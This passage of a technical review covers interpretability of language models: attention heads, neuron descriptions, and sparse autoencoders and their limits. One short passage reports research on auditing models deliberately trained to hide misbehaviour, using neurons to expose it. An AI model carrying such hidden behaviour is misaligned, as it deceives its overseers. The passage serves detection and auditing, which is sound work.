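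Large weights can also mean that a head is doing nothing. A head's weights must sum to one, so when there is nothing useful to fetch, the weight goes to a token whose content has almost no effect, known as an attention sink. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend in 100 passages from four novels. About 60% of the weight went to sinks, and 84% in one early layer. The definition of a sink is generous. It includes the first 64 positions and every line break, although the line-width head shows that attention to line breaks can be useful. Even so, a bright spot in an attention pattern often doesn't indicate a transfer of information.

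In 2019, researchers argued over whether attention weights could explain a model's predictions, mostly in small text classifiers. Some said they could not, because quite different weights could produce nearly the same output. Others replied that the weights could still be informative. Researchers who study heads now generally treat an attention pattern as a clue to follow up with tests.

Tests on a narrow task also have limits. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One head in a Qwen model seemed to encode which operation a question about clock times called for. Removing the head made the answers worse, and restoring its activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved the activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of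 the addition answer by 1.21. But a control activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34. The head evidently carried information about the prompt that the task needed, but did not carry "addition" in a form that could be moved to another prompt.

### Several jobs in one head, one job in several heads

If heads like the line-width head are common, the single head is a poor unit of explanation. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) read the ten features most closely associated with each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. They estimated that at least 90% of the heads were polysemantic, meaning that they do several unrelated jobs. This estimate depends on what counts as unrelated. The answer-selection head may have only one job, but its features are so different that it would probably have looked polysemantic in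 such a list.

A head can be polysemantic without superposition. A neuron writes along a single output direction, so later layers cannot distinguish its meanings without information from other neurons. A head in OPT-66B can write along up to 128 independent directions, so it can use a different direction for each of several functions. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head does this.

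In attention superposition, a layer would spread a behaviour over several heads that also contribute to other behaviours, so examining any one head alone would not reveal it. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a small model built to show this. The model has to learn more rules than it has heads, and each rule predicts the next token from the current token and one earlier token. The post also describes a two-head model in which one head writes a prediction and the other cancels it when the earlier token is the wrong one, so either head's output would be misleading without the other's.

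The evidence from real language models is indirect. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer whose features could draw on several heads at once. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that about a quarter of the units they extracted were spread over several heads. Both results describe what a replacement network learns, and the original model may not use the same units.

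Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, came closer by splitting a language model's weights themselves into pieces. When they removed a single piece of the query weights in one layer, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended there strongly, so one computation did span several heads. But they reserve the term "superposition" for layers that spread computations over a smaller number of heads, which this experiment did not establish. Their model had four layers and 67 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of OPT-66B. As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues suspected that attention superposition occurs in real large language models but knew of no confirmed example.

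Even a perfectly isolated unit might be hard to describe. A score's rank is roughly the number of independent comparisons it combines, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) gives its upper limit as the number of entries in the query. A unit of rank 1 would compare one property of the current token with one property of an earlier token. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from a modest number of such comparisons and could not match the originals closely. Luger and colleagues hope most units will have a rank between 2 and 6. But some, perhaps including answer selection, may in their view need nearly the full rank of a head, and researchers have little practice explaining units like that.

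### Attempts to replace heads with better units

Researchers have tried three methods of rewriting an attention layer as many simpler units, only a few of which are active at a time. Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the combined output of a layer's heads, in models of up to two billion parameters. In GPT-2 Small, they judged about 80% of the sampled features interpretable. Because these autoencoders start from the layer's output, they describe what information the layer moved but not why it attended where it did.

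Jermyn and colleagues trained a multi-token transcoder as the replacement layer. Each of its features moves information from one position to another using a fixed combination of the original heads' attention patterns. Researchers can therefore see which positions a feature reads from and which it writes to. The layer still takes the attention patterns directly from the original model.

Low-rank sparse attention, a method from He and colleagues, also learns new attention patterns. In each layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, it replaces the 32 heads with about 32,000 very small ones, of which 128 are active per token. For the prompt "36+62=", three of these small heads fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. The replacement needs 512 million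 parameters per layer instead of 64 million, and most of the small heads never become active.

In February 2026, OpenMOSS announced on its *Llamascopium* page a combination of this method with transcoders for the MLP layers. Two months later, Lin, Chanin and Hanna made it available on Neuronpedia for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, 2026). Users can select an attention unit and see which pairs of features led it to attend from one position to another.

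All three methods give each unit a single output direction, which suits a behaviour that always writes the same thing. Induction can copy almost any token, so the methods split it across many units. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features that each predict one particular token by induction, and He and colleagues list separate units for induction on last names, on abbreviations and in Italian. Someone who read only these lists might miss the general mechanism behind them. The scores that determine where a unit attends also remain high-rank, even in low-rank sparse attention, where groups of small heads share a full-sized QK circuit. He and colleagues tried to shrink these circuits, but performance fell. Luger and colleagues propose the more modest goal of splitting one polysemantic head into several that each do one job and together reproduce its output.

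### Thousands of heads

Inspecting every head in a large model takes a long time. At ten minutes per head, one person would need 768 hours to inspect all 4,608 heads of OPT-66B. Some heads may not be worth inspecting, since Bansal and colleagues could remove many with little loss, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones. Precomputed displays help, and Neuronpedia had more than 36,000 heads from 37 models on its site by June 2026, according to Lin and Chanin. Anthropic recommends storing only the largest weights in each pattern to keep the files small. Ranking heads by metrics shortens the search further, but it favours behaviour that researchers already know how to measure.

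The heads in the middle layers take the most time to interpret. Luger and colleagues found that attention patterns there are generally less readable than in early layers, as the answer-selection and same-set heads illustrate, so the researcher needs a feature dictionary and custom experiments. The difference also appears in small models. In GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers, Kissane and colleagues found mostly single tokens, word pairs and other simple syntax in the first four layers and more abstract concepts in the middle ones.

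Heads that attend far back in a long text have been studied less than those that work over short distances, although studying them could show, for example, how instructions at the start of a conversation still affect an answer much later. Oskin provides one of the few measurements, finding that a small group of heads in layers 15 to 22 of Mistral-7B did much of the useful long-distance retrieval. These heads found an earlier occurrence of the current word and copied what came after it. When a question described a distant passage without sharing any words with it, success fell from 95% near the front of the window to at most 16% at 32,000 tokens and beyond, even in a 70-billion-parameter model.

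It is less clear whether individual heads become harder to understand as models grow. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) states that each head appears to perform more functions in larger models. In Oskin's survey of Mistral-7B, the median head devoted only 23% of its attention outside the sinks to its most common operation. That could mean that heads have several functions, but the survey sorted attention by distance and type of token, so a head with one abstract job, such as answer selection, would also look scattered. Kissane and colleagues studied a model about sixty times smaller, but they sorted heads by the meaning of their features, so comparing the two surveys cannot show a trend with size.

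## Inspecting single neurons

To inspect a neuron, a researcher runs the model over a large collection of text, ranks the passages by how strongly they activate the neuron, and reads the top ones. If they all concern the Titanic, the researcher can hypothesize that the neuron responds to that topic. But OPT-66B has 512 neurons for every attention head, and at ten minutes per neuron, one person would need almost 190 years of full-time work to inspect them all. Researchers therefore often use a second language model to read the top passages and describe what activates the neuron.

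A description can sound convincing and still be wrong, so the next step is to test whether it predicts the neuron's activations on new text. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied this test to 100 randomly chosen neurons. GPT-4o-mini first described each neuron from the passages that activated it most. Using only that description, it then had to distinguish ten new passages in which the neuron fired from ten in which it did not. Average accuracy was about 61% in an ordinary transformer and 87% in one that keeps only its strongest neurons active, compared with 50% for guessing.

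In a more demanding test, called simulation, the language model predicts how strongly the neuron fires on every token. The researcher can compare these predictions with the real activations, or replace the real activations with the predictions and see how well the network still works.

### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The early results were poor. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two from 2023. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. At Anthropic, a rater used a rubric to score the neurons of a one-layer model out of 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

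*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the observations that led researchers away from interpreting single neurons. A neuron often fired on several unrelated inputs, and its description could change with the collection of text used to study it. Models also seemed to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate a neuron in layer 10 to one in layer 20. And models seemed to spread each fact over many neurons, so studying any single neuron would not explain how a model recalled a capital city.

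Superposition could explain why single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and it implied that researchers had to separate those concepts before studying anything else. Most tools built since then start with learned features or directions in the residual stream.

### Two poles and one main job

Interest in neurons returned in 2026, partly because researchers began to count them differently. A gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat the two signs as separate units. When the gate sum is large and positive, the activation is close to the product of the gate sum and the up sum:

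$$n_u \approx (x\cdot g_u)(x\cdot p_u) = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big[\big(x\cdot(p_u+g_u)\big)^2 - \big(x\cdot(g_u-p_u)\big)^2\Big]$$

The activation is strongly positive when the residual stream $x$ points along $p_u+g_u$, and strongly negative when it points along $g_u-p_u$. Shabalin and Piotrowski find that these directions are nearly perpendicular, so texts that produce a positive activation may have nothing in common with texts that produce a negative one. The two signs, which researchers call poles, also have opposite effects on the residual stream. Someone who doesn't examine the poles separately could think a neuron mixes two unrelated functions, even though each pole has only one.

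In October 2026, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata describes the essay as an informal working hypothesis. Cammarata reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models, including Kimi K3.

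Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to a process the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect others that resemble it. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw the neuron only after training might think the letters and the phrase were unrelated.

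Under superposition, concepts share a neuron because they do not interfere with each other, so knowing one of them does not help a researcher predict the others. Recursive generalization instead predicts a chain of resemblances that a researcher could follow. The best evidence for such a chain is a record of the neuron at several stages of training, because a determined reader can find some link between almost any two topics once training is over. Cammarata has followed neurons through training and says the pattern holds wherever it could be checked, including in vision models.

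Other neurons may appear to mix unrelated functions only because of the tools used to inspect them. One neuron fired on passages about the Titanic but also seemed to have unrelated functions. In many of the other passages, it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool didn't reveal this because it used only the text before the activation.

### Testing the neurons of a 35-billion-parameter model

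A month after the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They first tested how much Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, depends on weak activations. In each layer, the experts that the router chooses for a token contain 4,096 neurons. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. It should have risen far more if essential information were spread thinly over thousands of weak activations.

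The test left intact the shared expert, a block that runs on every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) included that block's neurons in the count and found that the model had kept about 18% of its active neurons. When all the neurons were ranked together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same rise in loss. That is still a small share, though dense models needed more, such as 21.5% in the largest Gemma 3. Average loss can also hide serious damage to performance on a few kinds of text.

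The router may make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert mostly numbers, that expert's neurons can fire on little else, whatever they compute. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much less on the token itself.

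Tigges and colleagues then counted how many functions each neuron had. They traced which earlier neurons drove an activation and which later ones used the output, and grouped activations with similar connections into modes. Two passages on different subjects can therefore belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way. Most neurons had either a single mode or one with a much larger causal effect than the others. The researchers accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", including a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

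*NeuronScope* (2026) groups a neuron's activations by meaning. It can split them into one cluster for causes and another for prepositions, and a language model then describes each cluster separately. This gives more precise descriptions of neurons that respond to several things, but it may separate passages that the rest of the network processes the same way.

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on each neuron and describe what it does. To test the descriptions, they used a judge model that saw only the description, and it could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron fires only on text about acids, the description "chemistry" is too broad, but it would still separate the right passages from recipes and football reports. Passages about other parts of chemistry would make a harder test.

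The simulation test depends more on detail. The researchers first removed a neuron and measured the damage to the model's predictions. They then put back activations that a language model had predicted from the description, which reversed 73% of the reversible damage. For example, suppose that removing a neuron raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10, and that the best possible result in this test is 2.02. The reversible damage is 0.08, and reversing 73% of it would bring the loss down to about 2.04. The 73% figure applies to strong activations, so it does not show that the descriptions also predict weak ones.

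The agents also wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do from a vague description.

High description scores can also mislead because they may reflect patterns in the text that the model does not use. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compared trained models with models whose weights were random and which had therefore learned nothing. In many of the comparisons, sparse autoencoders produced features with similar description scores for both. The study covered learned features, but the same could happen with neurons. Unlike the 95% figure, the simulation test guards against this by measuring the effect on the model's predictions.

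### Reading a neuron by what it writes

The passages that activate a neuron most strongly show what makes it fire, but not what it contributes. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, also examined neurons' output directions. They used the J-lens, a tool for finding which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates*.

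One neuron in layer 28 of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fires on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it raises the score of "John", although its inputs make it look polysemantic. An existing automated description, written from the texts that activate the neuron, does not include the name. The neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative, which subtracts its output direction, so a researcher who looked only at positive activations would miss this effect.

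Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They measured what a neuron adds on one occasion, whereas Cammarata's 90% comes from counting the jobs of a pole across many texts. The two measurements are connected because a neuron has only one output direction. If that direction carries a single concept, the neuron adds or subtracts that concept however varied its inputs are.

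Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Researchers can therefore use the same vocabulary to describe neurons in different layers, contrary to the earlier belief that each layer represents concepts in its own way. The older view was partly right about facts, since it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still work out how the model recalled it.

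A neuron's output weights can be informative even without running the model on any text. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) multiply a neuron's output direction by the unembedding to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A neuron with one clear concept should give extreme scores to a few tokens and scores near zero to the rest. They measure this with kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the average. In two older models, earlier researchers had identified neurons that each promote one concept. The median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in one model and 95% in the other.

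Avrahamy and colleagues use this to split a neuron into what they call vocabulary channels. Their method looks for a direction close to the neuron's weights but with higher kurtosis, hides the tokens that stand out, and searches again, 50 times in all. They apply it to both the gate and output weights. To test a channel taken from the gate weights, they have a language model write 40 texts that fit the channel's description and 40 that do not. The channel passes if the neuron fires significantly more strongly on the fitting texts. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline.

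Combined, the channel descriptions gave a better account of the whole neuron than descriptions based on top passages, winning two to three times as often in direct comparisons. Avrahamy and colleagues assume, based on earlier work, that most neurons are mixtures, which seems to contradict Cammarata. Their results do not settle the disagreement, because the method searches for 50 channels in every set of weights, so the number it finds is weak evidence of how many jobs the neuron has. Several channels could also be related parts of one job.

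### Strong and weak activations

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends on what counts as one job. Closely related idioms in two languages might count as one job or two. The estimate also depends on how far down the ranking the researcher reads. One neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. The Titanic neuron responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations, in small samples, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

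Cammarata thinks the exact figure matters less than why several things share a neuron. The essay includes a number because early reviewers felt lost without one. That is reasonable for a working hypothesis, but other researchers need a fixed definition before they can check the estimate. The inneratom-ai group has announced a labelling study to test the estimate. Comparing the 90% with OpenAI's 1.7% would be misleading because the models, the tools and the definition of success have changed since 2023.

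Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons in a Gemma 3 model with the features of a transcoder, a learned replacement for an MLP layer in which only a few features are active at a time. They tested how easily a language model could tell the passages that activate one neuron or feature from those that activate others. On the strongest activations, the neurons scored about as well as the transcoder features. When the passages came from the whole range of activation strengths, the neurons did noticeably worse. Their activations across this range fell into several clusters, each of which made sense by itself.

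Tigges and colleagues can reply that the model depends most on the activations that are easiest to describe, because they found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Weak activations therefore matter little to the average prediction. But a researcher usually investigates a single answer, and many weak contributions could have decided it if it scored only slightly above the alternatives.

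Some concepts also have no neuron of their own, even if we count only strong activations. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the neuron that best separated texts containing the phrase from other texts. The separation was nearly perfect, but the text that activated the chosen neuron most almost never contained the phrase. The neurons evidently responded to the phrases but responded even more strongly to something else. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the most activating text contained the phrase for 20.1% of the phrases. With transcoder features instead of neurons, the figure was 75.6%.

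Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar case when a Gemma model translated the Russian word for "red". The model had no dedicated "red" neuron in the layer they studied and instead activated three polysemantic ones. They regard this as preliminary evidence that some neurons really do combine several meanings, and that learned features can separate those meanings.

### Texts on which models fail

Researchers want to explain failures, which may occur on unusual inputs. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that Goodfire's results depend on the texts it used, and asks for tests on prompts with new patterns that the model has to learn on the spot, gibberish, rare tokens that produce strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get round a model's safety training. The post also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour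 better than reading the prompt does.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of models deliberately trained to misbehave with those of the original versions, which helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. They also used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output directions to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. These results show that some neurons are useful on difficult material, but Shone and Dunlap selected neurons that suited each purpose, so the results do not show that most neurons remain legible on such material.

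The research also calls for some caution because Cammarata and Tigges work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and benefits if customers believe that networks can be understood. That interest does not specifically favour neurons. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Goodfire's founder Eric Ho, credits the company with disentangling superposition, which Cammarata now considers a misreading of the evidence. Shone and Dunlap reached a similar view of neurons at Anthropic, which also has a stake in interpretability.

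### From readable neurons to an explained answer

Even if every neuron had a good description, a researcher would still have to work out how thousands of them produced an answer. Arora and colleagues did this for verb agreement, where a small circuit of neurons was enough. Another Goodfire study suggests how often such small groups can be found. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched ten million prompts for groups of neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They then tested these groups, of up to 128 neurons each, on new prompts.

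A group counted as explaining a layer's contribution if removing the group changed the prediction substantially, but the prediction stayed nearly the same when the group replaced almost all the other neurons in that layer. Some group met this standard for at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for randomly shuffled groups. Only 3.3% of prompts had a group that explained twelve or more layers.

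Most of the behaviours were simple. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify the groups, and about 62% completed common phrases or made particular words less likely. Only 3.7% were involved in retrieval and computation. The true share of prompts that small groups can explain may be higher, because the method covers only the last token position and can miss groups that the search data rarely activated. But interpreting these neurons still falls far short of explaining in general how the model reaches its answers.

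One of the groups also shows that a single neuron may reveal little about the cause of an answer. Its six neurons, in six layers, promote words that begin with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues switched off all other ordinary neurons in those layers and measured how far the next-word probabilities moved when they removed neurons from the group, where zero means no change. The change was 0.06 with all six neurons present, 4.56 with none, and 0.68 with only the strongest, in layer 14. Yet when the researchers removed only that neuron, the change stayed below 0.07 because the other five compensated.

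## Splitting activity into learned features

A concept with no neuron of its own, like "red" in the Gemma model above, may still have its own direction in the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds such directions by learning to rebuild each activation vector from a few features in a large dictionary. The training uses no concept labels, so researchers name the features afterwards by reading the texts that activate them, as they do with neurons.

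### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder, which adds the features up. In slightly simplified form, the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Feature $i$ has encoder weights $w_i$, a direction $v_i$ and an activation $f_i$, while $b_i$ and $c$ are constants that training sets. Training minimises this loss, averaged over many tokens:

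$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert v_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The second term includes the length of each direction, $\lVert v_i \rVert$, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making every activation tiny and every direction very long.

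Suppose a residual stream has only two numbers, and its value on a text about the Golden Gate Bridge is (1.24, 1.57). An invented dictionary has three features, all with directions of length 1 and constants of zero:

| Feature | Direction | Encoder weights | Weighted sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | (1, 0) | (1, −0.8) | −0.016 | 0 |
| San Francisco | (0, 1) | (−1.3, 1) | −0.042 | 0 |
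| Golden Gate Bridge | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 2 |

The decoder multiplies the last direction by 2 and gets (1.2, 1.6). The squared error is 0.04² + 0.03² = 0.0025. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.4 and the loss is 0.4025. The SAE could have matched the stream perfectly by setting "bridge" to 1.24 and "San Francisco" to 1.57, but the penalty, and therefore the loss, would have been 0.562. Training therefore favours the single, more specific feature.

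The penalty also makes activations slightly too low, which is called shrinkage. Lowering the Golden Gate activation from 2 to 1.9 raises the squared error to 0.0125 but cuts the penalty to 0.38, so the loss falls to 0.3925. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a method called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each token. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 uses JumpReLU, which sets a feature's activation to zero when it is below that feature's threshold, and penalises the number of active features instead of the size of their activations.

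Each method requires someone to choose, directly or indirectly, how many features should be active at once. Nobody knows the right number for a real language model, and a poor choice can ruin the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies, including an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features. TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when $k$ was 20, but only 23.4% when $k$ was 50.

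### Transcoders

An SAE trained on an MLP layer's output can show which concepts the layer wrote, but not how it computed them. A transcoder imitates the computation. It reads the residual stream just before the MLP and tries to predict what the MLP will add:

$$\hat{y} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + W_{\text{skip}}\,x, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{error}} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2$$

A feature's encoder weights now show what triggers it, and its direction shows what it then contributes. This makes transcoders useful for the attribution graphs described in the next section. The optional matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ handles the part of the MLP's behaviour that is a linear function of the input, so that the transcoder doesn't have to use features for it. Google DeepMind found that adding this matrix reduced the error.

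A model may also build up one concept over several layers, and separate transcoders would then each capture only part of it. A cross-layer transcoder lets one feature write to many layers, and explains a given share of a prediction with fewer features. But its parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. Google DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and one billion parameters.

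### More concepts, larger dictionaries, more text

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on a series of models of different sizes, all built like GPT-4. With the same number of features active per token, the larger models needed more features in the dictionary to reach the same reconstruction error.

Templeton and colleagues found that larger dictionaries can split a concept into more specific features and add features for new concepts. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The 1-million-feature dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the 4-million one had two, and the 34-million one had eleven, for more specific aspects of the city. Near the San Francisco features, the two larger dictionaries also had a group of features for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest.

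Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had a feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. As a rule of thumb, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features. The 34-million-feature dictionary had only about 12 million working features; the rest never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. The reconstruction can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

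The training text has to grow too. Goodfire says tens of millions of tokens are enough to train a useful SAE on a smaller model, while Kimi K2 Thinking needed billions. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. Computation is proportional to features times tokens, so doubling the number of features would require about 1.6 times the text and 3.1 times the computation. They don't expect growth to stay this slow, because there would be fewer and fewer training examples per feature. If every feature needs a fixed number of examples, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, doubling the number of features doubles the text and quadruples the computation.

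### Sizes and costs

In 2023, Anthropic demonstrated the method on a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Within three years, researchers had applied it to a model with a trillion parameters:

| Year | Model | Where | Largest dictionary | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle layer | 34 million features | Not stated |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | One layer, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million | 40 billion tokens |
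| 2024 | Llama 3.3 70B | Layer 50 | Not stated | Chat data |
| 2025 | Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters | Every layer | 1 million, at four layers per model | Ordinary text, then chat data |
| 2026 | Kimi K2 Thinking | One layer | Not stated | 3 billion tokens |

The largest published dictionaries date from 2024. Google DeepMind later trained smaller dictionaries on every layer of its models. Goodfire used far less text to train a dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking than OpenAI had used to train one for GPT-4, and called its work an initial pass.

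A dictionary can have more weights than the model it describes. Each feature needs one encoder weight and one decoder weight for every number in the residual stream. For a single layer of OPT-66B, 16 million features would take 9,216 × 2 × 16 million, or about 295 billion weights, over four times as many as the whole model has. Google DeepMind (2025) reports training more than a trillion parameters for Gemma Scope 2, compared with about 89 billion in the five sizes of Gemma 3, counting both the base and chat versions.

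Developers seldom publish how much computation they use to train these dictionaries. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that training the first Gemma Scope, which covered the Gemma 2 models, took about 15% as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B. A company that can train the model has enough computing power for that, but these dictionaries are far from complete. Templeton and colleagues think that finding all the features in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more computation than training the model did, and they conclude that researchers need significantly more efficient methods.

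### What the reconstruction leaves out

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, using fewer than 300 features per token on average. That left up to 35% of the variance missing. The percentage doesn't show whether the missing part matters to the model, so researchers also replace the original activations with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

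When Gao and colleagues replaced the activity at one layer of GPT-4 with a reconstruction from a 16-million-feature sparse autoencoder (SAE), the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. An older measure gives the same SAE a score of 98.2% because it compares the damage with that from setting the entire residual stream to zero, which wrecks the model so badly that even a bad reconstruction scores well. The 10% figure is more informative for someone who hopes to explain what a very capable model can do that a weaker one can't.

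Larger dictionaries may not remove all of the error. Gao and colleagues' results fit much better with the assumption that some error would remain however many features they added. The activations may contain noise, or concepts that do not correspond to single directions. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* also cites early evidence that scale alone will not solve the problem.

Unused features are an easier problem to fix. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, the share of features that never activated rose from 2% in the smallest to 65% in the largest. Gao and colleagues changed the starting weights and added a loss term that trains inactive features. With these changes, the share was 7% in their largest dictionary.

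### Features that split or absorb one another

The San Francisco features are an example of splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Splitting can help when a researcher wants detail, but it makes the number of features depend on the dictionary as well as the model. Someone who wants to study or suppress a concept may also have to find all the features it was split into, eleven in this case.

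Absorption is easier to miss. In the invented example, the "bridge" feature did not activate on a text about the Golden Gate Bridge, because the Golden Gate feature had taken over its role. A researcher who used the "bridge" feature as a detector would find that it detected most bridges but missed this one for no obvious reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an inactive feature does not prove that the information is absent.

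Both faults arise because training rewards sparsity, so better data will not necessarily fix them. One attempted fix, the Matryoshka SAE, nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires the small ones to reconstruct the activity on their own, which should keep general features from becoming narrower. Google DeepMind used this training for Gemma Scope 2 but still lists as an open question whether it resolves splitting.

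A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can score well without having learned much. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed at its random starting values. When a classifier could use only the five most useful features, the partly random versions scored within 3% to 8% of the fully trained ones. Another version, whose decoder could move only slightly from its random start, preserved the language model's predictions about as well as ordinary SAEs. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that the features match the concepts the model uses.

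### Detecting a concept

Researchers who already know what they are looking for can collect labelled examples and train a simple classifier, called a probe, directly on the activations, without using a dictionary. An SAE is useful for detection only if its features do better than a probe, or do nearly as well and are easier to understand.

Some comparisons favoured SAEs because the baseline was weak. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe positive results on Gemma models in which the ordinary probe used only the last token's activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) let ordinary probes combine information from every token, the apparent advantage of SAE features shrank. The weaker baseline clearly contributes to the disagreement, but it may not explain all of it, because the two studies differ in other respects.

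Individual features can still be fairly good detectors. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested a 65,000-feature dictionary for a small Gemma 2 model on 113 classification datasets. The best single feature for each dataset averaged 76% accuracy, and five features averaged 80%.

### Steering a model

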